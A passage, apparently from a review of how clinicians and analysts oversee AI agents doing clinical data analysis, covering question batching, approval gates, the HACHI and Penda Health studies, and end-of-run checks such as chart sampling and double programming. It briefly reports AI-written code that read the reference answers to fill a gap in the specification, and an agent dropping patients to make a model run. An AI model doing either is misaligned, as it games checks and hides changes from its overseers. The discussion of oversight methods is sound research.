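reuse(v) = same(v) and available(v) and reuse(p) for every parent p

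The program keeps an old result if its fingerprint hasn't changed, its stored data still exist, and the program can also keep everything the result was built on. The order of the agent's work doesn't matter. One test cohort required high potassium within seven days of a paracentesis, a procedure that drains fluid from the abdomen. When the researchers widened the window to 14 days, the program kept the potassium and procedure results and recomputed only the time relation and the steps that depended on it. In another cohort, raising the potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0 made the old laboratory result invalid, so the program queried those values again.

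The researchers tested the language part on 126 corrections in 100 scenarios and compared it with a version that rewrote the whole list each time. Making local changes instead of full rewrites cut the average time to process a correction from 48.6 to 17.1 seconds (64.8 percent) after the agent had finished its list, and from 69.7 to 38.8 seconds (44.3 percent) while it was still working. Accuracy was about the same, at 77.0 percent for local changes and 76.4 percent for full rewrites, and the difference could easily be chance. The accuracy score combines the share of the required rules that the agent produced with the share of its rules that were right.

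Each correction took about half a minute less, which is trivial next to half an hour of an analyst's time. The timing covered only interpreting the correction, not the database work. On a large hospital database, the more valuable saving would come from not repeating slow queries or rereading thousands of clinical notes. The researchers demonstrated reusing database results on only three corrections and didn't time it.

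The 64.8 percent figure also comes from only 15 corrections, because the researchers made the other 111 while the agent was still working. Both versions used a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a stronger model might give different results. The researchers scripted the corrections from clinical trial entry criteria, and real clinicians may word theirs less clearly or change their minds halfway through.

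Local changes also carry a risk, because each rule can be right while the combination is wrong. In the 35 cases where the researchers could compare the logic, it was correct 85.7 percent of the time with local changes and 94.3 percent with full rewrites, though this gap could also be due to chance. The local version asked for clarification on one of the eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, and the full-rewrite version asked on four. A team that adopts the faster local method may therefore get a quick result that doesn't match what the clinician meant.

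### Sending questions together, or sending fewer

An agent can hold its questions and send them as a batch, so that the expert is interrupted only once. Suppose she needs ten minutes to answer each question and 20 minutes to get back into her own work after each interruption. Four separate questions then take two hours of her time, while a batch of four takes one, which reduces the time per question from 30 minutes to 15. Batching can still be worthwhile if it makes her somewhat less careful. If each choice has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong choice wastes 20 hours, and she would correct 80 percent of wrong choices when asked separately, batching is better as long as she still corrects more than about 68 percent.

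*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for how much of a user's attention an agent takes up. Each message adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the question was avoidable. A language model judges both, and is instructed to favour messages that ask for a single thing when it rates readability. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort matched the score 75 percent of the time.

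The score can't show when a batch has become too long, though. The penalty is at most three units for one message and at least three for three messages, so combining three questions always scores at least as well as sending them separately. A batch can also contain questions that depend on each other. If the cardiologist's first answer limits the study to each patient's first admission, a later question about linking repeat visits may be pointless. And while the agent waits to fill the batch, it may be building on a choice that the expert would have corrected if asked earlier.

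Another approach is to limit the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues limited eight models to one to three questions per task in customer service, with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions on average. The limits cut the attention score by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task reward. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the score by another 13 percent with little further loss of reward. A shop may accept this loss of reward in return for fewer questions, but a research team would want to know which errors caused it.

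Telling the agent how valuable the user's time is can also make it more selective about asking questions. *LHAW* (2026) described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in several ways, ranging from a supervisor who was in the session to answer questions to an executive. The more valuable the user's time, the more each question improved the result. Ho and colleagues' warning to their agents about a researcher's time had no such effect, but those agents already hardly asked anything.

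### Waiting for an answer without stopping

If the expert can answer when it suits her, she can finish her current task first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who answers in this way. The model has separate penalties for the time a task remains unfinished, each search the agent makes, notifying the person, and the person's time to answer. While a question waits, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or search for the answer itself. If it finds the answer, it withdraws the question, and the person has lost only the moment spent noticing the notification.

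In this model, each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the hospital's documentation explains the drug tables, and that one search has a 50 percent chance of finding the explanation if it exists. The first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. After one failure, the next search's chance of success falls to 21 percent, and after two, to 14 percent. After enough failures, the agent does better to rely on the analyst.

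Having plenty of other work can be a reason for the agent to ask sooner. It can't do that work while searching for an answer itself, but it can while the analyst looks up the answer. Suppose the agent has six hours of independent work and the analyst replies four hours after any question. If the agent asks at the start, it will have finished that work and received the answer after six hours, rather than the ten it would take if it asked at the end.

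When several agents have questions waiting, the best order for answering them depends on the whole set. Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking based on each task alone is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know their chances of finding the information.

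For a clinical agent, the main danger is misjudging which work is independent of the answer it is waiting for. It can safely clean the laboratory values while it waits for an answer about the drug tables. If it also selects covariates by comparing treated and untreated patients, it has already used the unconfirmed table. The analyst may reply hours later, when she no longer remembers the context, so the question has to make sense on its own.

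### Carrying on when no answer comes

Setting a deadline for the expert's reply limits how long a run sits idle. For example, the agent might write that it will use the administration table unless it hears otherwise by five o'clock. If that choice has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and would take two hours to redo, the expected rework is 12 minutes, which is usually better than waiting overnight for an answer.

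However, that calculation assumes that the analyst replies. If she never does, nobody corrects a wrong default, and the expected loss is the same as if the agent hadn't asked. The loss may be greater in practice, because colleagues who see the question in the log may take her silence for agreement. The team can reduce this risk by marking the choice as unconfirmed in the results and hiding the hazard ratio until someone confirms the choice. If the choice could reverse the conclusion, it is safer for the agent to wait for a reply.

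The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested limits on how many questions an agent could ask. An agent that reached its limit had to continue without an answer. But those agents didn't announce a default, and users couldn't object later.

### Interrupting only for serious problems

The best-studied example of selective interruption is AI Consult, built by Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It uses a language model to review a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. If it finds no concern, it shows a green tick. If the concern is moderate, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore. If the concern is serious, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The green tick also saves attention, because when the tool was tested without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

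*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

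The pop-ups alone did little. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. It had also made the software faster and more reliable. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 40 percent.

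Only the top tier, red, interrupted clinicians, but the first check was still red in 45 percent of visits at the start and 35 percent at the end. Penda had already relaxed its standard for missing details in a patient's history, because early versions produced so many red warnings that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked. A more lenient threshold leaves more problems in the tiers clinicians can ignore. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the final treatment check was red, but also in 54 percent where it was yellow and 34 percent where it was green.

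*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial of nearly the same tool, followed patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so any extra time was small.

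Interrupting someone evidently doesn't ensure that they will act on a good warning. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases.

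An analysis agent would also have to recognise which of its choices are serious, with less information to judge by than a tool that checks for missing vital signs. It might well mark the choice between two drug tables red because that choice looks important, but it would probably have marked the strict inequality in the eye study green.

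## Which decisions should wait for approval during the run?

An approval gate stops the run whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. In the eye study, a gate that displayed the cohort rules would have shown a reader the strict inequality every time, even though the agent never treated it as doubtful. Agents are unlikely to raise such points themselves. In AM-BENCH, agents missing a constraint asked a question in only about one run in 25.

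Gates can also stop an early error, such as using the wrong drug table, from spreading through later stages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that analyse genetic and other biological data, describes the same risk. A gate before the results also keeps the hazard ratio from influencing the choice of cohort.

### What stopping every time costs

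In the rule for asking, p is the chance that a particular choice is wrong. The run stops at a gate even when there is no reason for doubt, so p there is the agent's average error rate for that kind of choice. In the same invented example as before, a mistake wastes 20 hours, a question takes half an hour, and a careful analyst corrects 80 percent of wrong choices and spoils 2 percent of right ones. If the agent gets a choice wrong 5 percent of the time, stopping for approval saves 25 minutes on average but takes 30 minutes.

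An approval gate is more worthwhile when it covers several choices together. Suppose a cohort depends on six choices, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. At least one will be wrong in about 26 percent of runs. An hour spent reviewing the whole cohort saves about four hours, provided the analyst is as reliable with six choices as with one. If she corrects only 30 percent of wrong cohorts, the saving falls to about 78 minutes, which is about 18 minutes more than the review takes.

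These figures leave out the time the run sits idle, as do the estimates Li and colleagues collected from five analysts who had used the Mayo Clinic agent. For a common type of study, the analysts' median estimate was 40 hours of active work without the agent and 28 hours with it, but Li and colleagues told them to assume that physicians answered immediately.

A more serious objection is that people may approve things they can't judge. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of work with nine researchers from seven cancer research teams. The researchers used Libretto, a tool in which a language model extracts facts such as cancer stage from clinical notes. Libretto let them choose which notes the model read by editing filters in SQL, the standard language for database queries, but most of them could neither understand nor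 change the filters.

Libretto also generated written instructions for the model in plain English, with a description of the output and some examples, but this didn't solve the problem. One researcher, unsure where parts of the text came from, "started eyeballing it" to see whether it looked reasonable. The researchers made no major edits to the generated drafts, even when a draft didn't match their goals. If they had been asked to approve the instructions at that point, they would have done so without much review.

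The same researchers found it easy to check an extracted fact when Libretto showed them the passage it came from. They were worse at predicting where the model would do poorly. One expected cancer stage to be easy, knowing where to look for it, but it was among the hardest items, partly because the stage changes over time and different specialists describe it differently. A team that puts approval gates only where its experts expect trouble may therefore put them in the wrong places.

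### Four rounds of review in HACHI

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of experts correcting an agent's choices during a clinical analysis. It describes HACHI, a system that builds prediction models from clinical notes. Each model is a short list of weighted yes-or-no questions about the patient, called concepts.

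The agent first extracts key phrases from the notes, finds those most closely associated with the outcome, and uses them to propose concepts, phrased as questions about the patient. A language model then answers each question for every patient. If a new concept predicts the outcome better than one already in the prediction model, the agent swaps them. After ten cycles, the experts review the concepts and weights, the answers for individual patients, and the patients the prediction model got wrong. Data scientists turn the experts' objections into new instructions, data or code for the next round.

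In the first case study, HACHI had to predict which children in an emergency department had a traumatic brain injury. These predictions could help doctors decide who needs a CT scan, which can find the injury but exposes the child to radiation. The data came from 400 children with the injury and 400 without it, at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of a Californian children's hospital. The reviewing team was a paediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists.

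The first model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.92. AUC is the equivalent of concordance for a yes-or-no outcome, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But one of the model's five concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover only from the CT scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order.

The team had tried to prevent this kind of leak by using only the history and examination section of doctors' notes, and other notes only if staff had written them before the scan. But many children had come from another emergency department already diagnosed, so their notes contained the diagnosis even when written before the hospital's own scan. After the team removed children with earlier scan results, 304 of the 400 injured children remained.

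Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, regardless of the score. This captured how doctors wrote their notes and did not directly describe the child. The team told the agent to ask only about characteristics of the patient.

The second model's AUC was 0.90, but it assigned higher risk to patients with a normal coma score. After the clinician objected, an automatic check allowed the agent to add a concept only if its weight had the sign that the language model predicted. The check therefore depended on the language model's medical knowledge. The first model had also given a positive weight to being free of seizures, which looks like the same problem, but the recorded feedback on that round doesn't mention it.

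The third model also had an overall AUC of 0.90, and its concepts looked sensible, but when the team separated the campuses, the AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three quarters of the patients and receives more severe, selectively referred cases. Loss of consciousness, the model's main concept, distinguished injured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. The team gave the two campuses equal weight, and the fourth model reached 0.93 at Oakland, 0.80 at Mission Bay and 0.91 overall. The Mission Bay figures are less certain because they come from fewer children.

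The first model had the highest overall AUC of the four, even though it relied on information that a doctor wouldn't have when deciding on a scan. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of problem as a general reason why accuracy can't replace expert review. In one of its examples, an agent predicted the variable "Event Status" partly from another variable, "Alive Status", with excellent accuracy.

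Their earlier system, CliMB-DC, also involves experts during the run. One agent plans the work and another writes and runs the code. The system asks the expert what a variable means, whether it leaks the outcome and whether to drop it. If the expert objects, the planning agent can return to the faulty step before finishing the analysis.

HACHI's second case study concerned kidney injury after general surgery, with 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't. The first model's AUC was 0.60. The default instructions mentioned only patient characteristics, and the team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Adding the type of operation, more specific concepts and some of the clinician's suggestions raised the AUC to 0.70.

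In the third round, the team asked for definitions precise enough for two clinicians to apply in the same way, such as defining good exercise tolerance as being able to climb two flights of stairs. The AUC rose to 0.73. But on patients from a later period, the three models scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the last round didn't improve accuracy for those patients. Clearer definitions may still make the model easier to use.

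Each round took the team one to two hours of review. If all five members of the brain injury team attended throughout, four rounds took 20 to 40 person-hours. That is a lot for one model, though building one the usual way also takes many hours of manual chart review and discussion.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues compared the final brain injury model with a widely used clinical rule (AUC 0.75 on the same notes) and with a model built from a single list of suggested risk factors (AUC 0.88). They didn't compare it with an agent that had criticised its own work for the same number of rounds, so the experts' exact contribution is unknown. However, running more cycles within a round didn't significantly improve accuracy. HACHI's developers also took part in the reviews, and a hospital without them might do less well.

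### Approving the cohort before the results

HACHI's experts saw each model's accuracy as they reviewed it. At the Mayo Clinic, investigators confirm the cohort before the agent analyses outcomes. Li and colleagues also divide the work between physicians, who confirm the research question, the treatments, the clinical definitions and the quantity the study will estimate, and analysts, who review the source tables, the links between records and the number of patients each rule removes.

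The agent then records these decisions in what Li and colleagues call contracts, which are structured records that each stage passes to the next. A contract lists the approved sources, the identities of patients and admissions, the treatment groups and the date from which follow-up starts. It also specifies what the next stage must produce and which checks the output must pass. If the analyst has approved the administration table, the contract requires every later stage to use it. Without such a record, an approval might affect only the step the analyst reviewed.

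The researchers tested how the agent responds when a decision changes. They ran 24 study protocols on each of four synthetic databases twice, for 192 runs. In each run, the agent built a cohort, received a scripted clarification that replaced one requirement, such as the source of treatment data or the starting date, and revised its work. A result counted as correct only if all five parts matched the reference, from the patient list to the count after each rule.

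The full system supplied the relevant written procedures for the hospital's records at each stage. Three other set-ups used the same workflow and language model but different information.

| Information available to the agent | Correct before clarification | Correct after clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema only | 32 of 192 | 33 of 192 |
| Data dictionary and source documents | 23 of 192 | 13 of 192 |
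| Local procedures, found by searching | 140 of 192 | 132 of 192 |
| Local procedures, supplied at each stage (full system) | 173 of 192 | 181 of 192 |

The researchers recalculated the reference cohort after replacing the requirement, so the correct answer differs between the two columns. The 11 runs that went from correct to incorrect under the full system met the original requirement and then failed to meet the new one, so they don't show that a clarification damaged a correct answer to an unchanged question. The net gain of eight doesn't measure the benefit of clarification either, because the new requirements may have been easier and no run got a second attempt without a clarification.

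All four set-ups faced the same new requirements, so comparing them is more informative. After the clarification, two did worse and the full system did better, which suggests that an agent needs good guidance to apply an expert's correction fully. The guidance mattered most in the three complex databases, where the full system got 137 of 144 revised cohorts right and the set-up that searched the same procedures got 87. In the simple database, the full system got 44 of 48 right and the search set-up got 45.

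When a requirement changes, approval of the old cohort should lapse, even if that cohort was correct. The full system failed 19 runs before the clarification and got all 19 right afterwards, so its 11 final failures were all runs it had originally got right. A team that rechecked only the cohorts it had rejected the first time would have missed all 11. Software that rebuilds only the affected steps, as CohortFlow does, could reduce how much the reviewer has to reread.

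An automatic check can catch some obvious failures, such as an empty cohort, before an expert opens the approval screen. Li and colleagues adapted two other agent systems to the largest database, which had 1,024 tables, and ran each 48 times. After the clarification, 43 of their programs ran successfully but returned an empty cohort, although the correct one contained patients. A plausible count doesn't prove that a cohort is correct, because two cohorts can be the same size and contain different patients.

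### What should the clinician see?

Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Means to an End"*, argue that an agent's workflow should be built around intermediate artifacts. A log of everything the agent did is too long and technical to serve as one. They describe three forms that have worked in their projects: a readable query, a definition in ordinary language, and a clinical note excerpt shown beside the model's answer.

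*Tempo* (2025), a tool for building prediction models with clinicians, has a readable query language. For example, `count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}` counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. A clinician who has never programmed could ask why the period is 30 days, or whether a telephone call counts as a visit.

*TempoQL* (Ma, Boyce and colleagues, 2025) extended the language to several common hospital database formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote queries of 12 basic types, with 10 attempts at each. Its queries were correct 81.5 percent of the time in TempoQL and 31.9 percent in SQL. Silent errors, in which a query ran but returned the wrong result, occurred in 1.7 percent of the TempoQL queries and 35.3 percent of the SQL queries. The language's designers chose the query types, and newer models may write much better SQL.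 Ma and colleagues have not yet tested whether users can find mistakes in TempoQL queries.

A readable query also lets the expert at a gate approve the same text that the computer runs. A clear summary written by the agent can still differ from its code, as some analysis plans did in the runs that Wu and colleagues examined. If a team uses SQL, it should have ordinary software, rather than the agent, summarize the finished query and show the number of patients before and after each rule.

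A clinician who sees the intermediate counts can catch a problem that isn't visible in any single rule. Ma and colleagues looked for kidney injury in the 90 days after a first prescription of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. Their database contained 129 records of the drug and about 59,000 of kidney injury, but only three cases met all the conditions. The records ended in 2018, when doctors had only begun to prescribe the drug widely. Even if the query was correct, a clinician who saw those numbers would know the study wasn't feasible.

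Experts can also judge a model by the patients it picks out. In one *Tempo* case study, a model predicted which intensive care patients with sepsis would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The groups with the most positive predictions always included patients who had already received the drugs. An expert in medical data analysis concluded that clinicians would learn nothing new from the model, and rebuilt it without patients who had received vasopressors in the previous eight hours.

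In another case, the team wanted to predict which patients receiving care at home would return to hospital. The tool warned that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was enough to make nearly the same predictions as the full model. A pharmacy expert called such a model unsurprising and suggested looking for preventable causes within each disease. The team tried this for kidney disease, but with only 1,849 patients, the AUC was 0.51. The review didn't produce a useful model, but it stopped the team from refining the unsurprising one.

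Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, who worked on both HACHI and Tempo, acknowledge that it is still hard to show quantitatively that intermediate artifacts improve an analysis. They also suggest that the HACHI team might have caught the brain bleed leak earlier if the data extraction step had displayed when staff wrote each note. The experts found the leak at the first review, after the agent had already built a model on it.

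### Four tests for placing a gate

Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues suggest choosing where an agent should stop by considering how an experienced person would do the task, where a choice depends on values or expert intuition, and where a different answer would change the problem itself. These considerations, the rule for asking and the experience with Libretto suggest four tests.

A decision should wait for approval only if it could change the result. The team can't know in advance how much a particular cutoff will matter, so it has to judge by the type of decision.

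A decision that waits for approval should also depend on clinical judgement or values. If the right answer is already in the analysis plan, a program can check the code against the plan with less effort than an expert and without errors from fatigue. No program can settle how to weigh a model's accuracy at Mission Bay against its accuracy at Oakland.

The third test is whether the choice is hard to undo. Undoing it may take hours of rework, or it may be impossible, as when investigators have already seen the results.

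Finally, the reviewer must be able to understand what is on the screen. If they can't, r in the rule for asking is close to zero, and the gate takes up time and makes the analysis look better checked than it is. The team then needs a clearer artifact or a different reviewer.

The table applies these tests to five decisions in the heart failure study. The answers are judgements based on the evidence above, because no study has compared where to place approval gates in clinical data analysis.

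| Decision | Can it change the result? | Does it need judgement or values? | Is it costly to undo? | Can the reviewer read it? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Yes | Yes, and knowledge of local records | Yes, every later step uses it | Yes, as rules with patient counts | Always, before any results |
| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, once anyone has seen results | Yes, in a few sentences | Always, together with the cohort |
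| New exclusions during the run | Often | Usually | Yes, they change the cohort | Yes, as the number and type of patients removed | Whenever the agent proposes one |
| Model formula | Yes | Partly | Cheap to rerun, but people remember the first result | By a biostatistician; by a clinician only as a list of variables | Approve the variables with the cohort, then stop only if the code differs |
| Release of patient data | No | Yes, about privacy | Impossible to undo | Yes, as a list of what leaves and who receives it | Always |

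A typical run would therefore have two fixed stops for approval, one before the results and one before any patient data leave the hospital. At the first stop, the cardiologist might read that the study includes patients with an ejection fraction of 40 percent or below, and how many have a value of exactly 40. The data analyst would confirm the drug table. The same screen can define the outcome as unplanned admission for heart failure, with death at home treated as a competing event. The biostatistician should also see this definition.

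Exclusions need a separate rule because they often arise after the first approval. Suppose the model crashes because some patients have no kidney measurement, and the agent removes those patients to make it run. They may be the healthiest patients, whose doctors saw no reason for a test. Ang and colleagues distinguish repairs that fix a broken command or file path from repairs that change a threshold or a statistical comparison. An agent can make the first kind without asking, but it should wait for approval before making the second. Ang and colleagues also warn that keeping only the final successful run can hide the alternatives that led to it, so the log should include the version that crashed.

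Even a well-justified exclusion can change which patients a study is about. After the HACHI team removed children who had already had a scan, the model applied to children whose doctors had not yet decided whether to order one. This was the right group, but it took a clinician to recognise that.

A structured form works better than a page of code for approving the model formula. *From study design to executable code* (2026) describes THESEUS, a system that converts a written study description into four fields before it generates any code: the study period, the follow-up window, the outcome model, and the method of adjusting for differences between treated and untreated patients. A biostatistician could approve those fields and the list of variables at the first gate. Software could then compare the list with the finished formula and stop the run if they differ, as happened when the agent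 in the eye study added injection count. The biostatistician would need to recheck only the runs that stopped.

Releasing patient data needs approval even though it doesn't affect the hazard ratio, because nobody can recall records once they leave the hospital. The team can reduce how often this decision comes up by limiting what the agent can access. For example, the language model in TempoQL can search the names and codes of clinical items but never sees a patient's data. Someone who knows the privacy rules and data agreements should approve any release that is still necessary. A cardiologist may be the right person to define a readmission but may not know whether the hospital allows a patient-level table to go to an outside collaborator.

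## What can a check at the end of the run catch?

At the approval gate, the cardiologist accepted a rule about ejection fraction and the data analyst confirmed the drug table. They couldn't yet know whether the agent's final code would follow the rule, whether individual entries in the table were right, or whether the manuscript would match the numbers. These can be checked only in end-of-run validation.

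A team can check a finished analysis in four ways. Someone can read the results, read the code against the statistical analysis plan (SAP), or compare a sample of records with the patients' charts. A second analyst can also redo the work from the SAP without seeing the first version, which drug companies call double programming. The table shows whether each check can catch errors that could occur in the heart failure study. The answers are inferences from how each check works, and they assume an attentive checker.

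| Error | Reading the results | Reading the code against the SAP | Comparing sampled records with charts | Independent re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an ejection fraction of exactly 40 percent missing from the cohort | No | Yes, if the SAP states the boundary | Only if the sample includes excluded patients | Yes, if the second analyst includes them |
| Extra variable in the model | Only if the results list every variable | Yes | No | Yes |
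| Withheld doses recorded as given | No | No | Yes, if the nurse's notes mention it | No, if it uses the same table |
| Diagnosis misread from a doctor's note | Rarely | No | Yes | Only if the second analyst rereads the notes |
| Unsuitable method in the SAP | Sometimes | No | No | No, if it follows the same SAP |
| Text that claims more than the numbers support | Yes | No | No | No |

### Reading the results

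Checking the text against the output catches copying errors, but agents seem to make few of them. Wu and colleagues compared each results summary in the eye study with the log of its run, line by line, and found the numbers accurate in nearly every case. One summary accurately reported the output of code that had wrongly defined the cohort for the second outcome.

Trained readers also miss errors in result tables when finding them takes calculation. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, simulated ten sets of tables from a lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each set, such as percentages that didn't match their counts. Seven biostatisticians each checked one set for 15 minutes to an hour, and could write their own checks in R or SAS. They found fewer errors than PROVE, the researchers' software, and their results varied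 more. They often missed errors when finding them required recalculating a value or comparing tables, and they marked some correct values that looked suspicious.

PROVE can use a language model to work out what each row of a table describes, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. When the tables used unfamiliar labels, PROVE found 99.3 percent of the planted errors with the language model's help and 52.7 percent when it relied on exact wording. Every planted error belonged to a type that PROVE had a rule for, so its performance on other errors is unknown. It would probably pass a study built on the wrong drug table, because the percentages would still add up and the tables would agree with each other.

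### Reading the code against the plan

Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting the model formula, the entry rules and the structure of the data instead of relying on the main estimates. A team running a new study has no reference results to narrow the search, so it would have to open every script.

A short list of questions makes the final check manageable. In the heart failure study, the biostatistician could check whether the code uses "less than 40" or "40 or less", which variables are in the formula, and how it treats deaths at home. The data analyst could check which table the query reads. Someone should also rerun the saved script to confirm that it produces the reported numbers.

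This check can only catch departures from the SAP. One of the agent's plans in the eye study said that injection count "may be used" as a covariate, so code would comply with or without it. If the plan repeated the flaws in the original study's R script, code that followed it exactly would also pass.

Software can do part of the reading, but it may give the reviewer a long list. In *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran an automatic code reviewer on about 850 lines of Python that Claude had written to prepare clinical trial data. It reported 207 problems. Two thirds concerned the code's structure, such as overlong functions, and most of the 36 warnings about hard-coded values were false alarms. One warning was serious, because the code had read the reference answers to work out how the trial grouped its small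 sites, which the specification didn't explain.

### What a sample of charts can show

A script can follow the statistical analysis plan perfectly and still use false records. Someone has to open the patients' charts to find them, and there is usually time to check only a sample.

If the data analyst compares 300 randomly chosen records with the charts and finds no errors, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In a database of 10,000 records, that rate would still mean about 100 wrong ones. When a check finds no errors, she can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of records checked, which gives about 10 percent for 30 records and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

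The calculation holds only if she notices every error in the sample. If she notices only half, finding no errors in 300 records is compatible with an error rate of about 2 percent.

A team that expects some errors and wants to estimate accuracy needs a different formula. For an expected accuracy p, a margin of error m and 95 percent confidence, the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a paper on turning hospital discharge summaries into structured data, assumed an accuracy of 80 percent and a margin of error of six percentage points, which requires checking 171 cases for each section of the summaries. A margin of three points would require 683. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the original text and found that 92.2 to 99.8 percent were correct, depending on the section.

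To find patients the agent wrongly excluded, the analyst has to sample the excluded patients as well as the included ones. Suppose the agent excluded 45,000 patients, 150 of them wrongly because their ejection fraction was exactly 40 percent. In a random sample of 300 excluded patients, she would find one of the 150 on average, and she has a 37 percent chance of finding none. Sampling near the cutoff would work much better, and that is also where the agent lost the 184 eyes in the eye study. If 1,500 of the excluded patients are within two points of the cutoff, including all 150, she could check 30 random charts from that group and have only about a 4 percent chance of finding none of the 150.

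Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, report that four reviewers spent 100 hours over six months reading the charts of 100 of a study's 1,000 patients. At that rate, a sample of 300 would take 300 hours. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues found that the cancer researchers who tried Libretto regarded labelling a sample by hand as a major bottleneck and preferred informal checks. Informal checks can improve the instructions given to a model, but they don't provide an error rate.

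Sampling in waves can reduce the work. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a cautious first sample to learn about data quality, then a more targeted one. The chart review also revealed that the extraction program wrongly expected vital signs at every visit. An assumption like that can affect every patient, so a few charts may be enough to expose it.

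Chart reviewers make mistakes too. In the study by Lotspeich and colleagues, some reviewers recorded values from outside the study period. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), several of the model's apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the experts' labels. In *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* (2025), oncologists annotated the records of 366 out of 7,756 breast cancer patients as a reference, and a senior colleague rechecked 37 of the 366. Even if the colleague had found no errors, about 8 percent of the reference records could still contain one.

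### Redoing the analysis

In a clinical trial, a second programmer often rebuilds the datasets from the specification without seeing the first programmer's code, then investigates any differences between the two versions. Yan and Zhang cite an estimate that this checking takes 30 to 50 percent of programming effort. They gave the second programmer's job to Claude, using public data on 254 people from an Alzheimer's drug trial.

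Before writing code, Claude listed each variable's source and logic and flagged 11 ambiguities in the specification, such as how to treat incomplete dates, for a human programmer to resolve. Across the five datasets, the average match with the official values ranged from 97.1 to 100 percent. The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review, compared with an estimated three to five days for a programmer working by hand.

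The official datasets had already passed validation, so the test measured how well Claude could reproduce good data, not how often a comparison with Claude's version would expose bad data. That depends on whether the two programmers make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model may make the same ones. Suppose each gets a particular choice wrong 5 percent of the time, and the second repeats 80 percent of the first one's mistakes. The comparison will then miss the 4 percent of cases where both are wrong in the same way. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong 0.25 percent of the time.

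Yan and Zhang warn about this and rely on the human programmer as the independent reviewer. Even a model from another developer would start from the same statistical analysis plan and the same records. The team should also compare the lists of patients included in the two analyses, because analyses of different patients can produce the same hazard ratio.

When the versions differ, someone has to decide which is right. In the Alzheimer's data, the worst match, 90.9 percent, was for a variable that assigns visits to time points. Yan and Zhang trace the differences to an ambiguous specification. Re-analysis was useful there because it exposed a choice the specification should have settled.

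### When the reviewer sees the model's answer first

Some of the information a study needs, such as why a patient stopped a drug, may appear only in doctors' notes. Trained staff called abstractors read the notes and enter this information in a database. In many projects, a language model now fills in the database first and people check its work.

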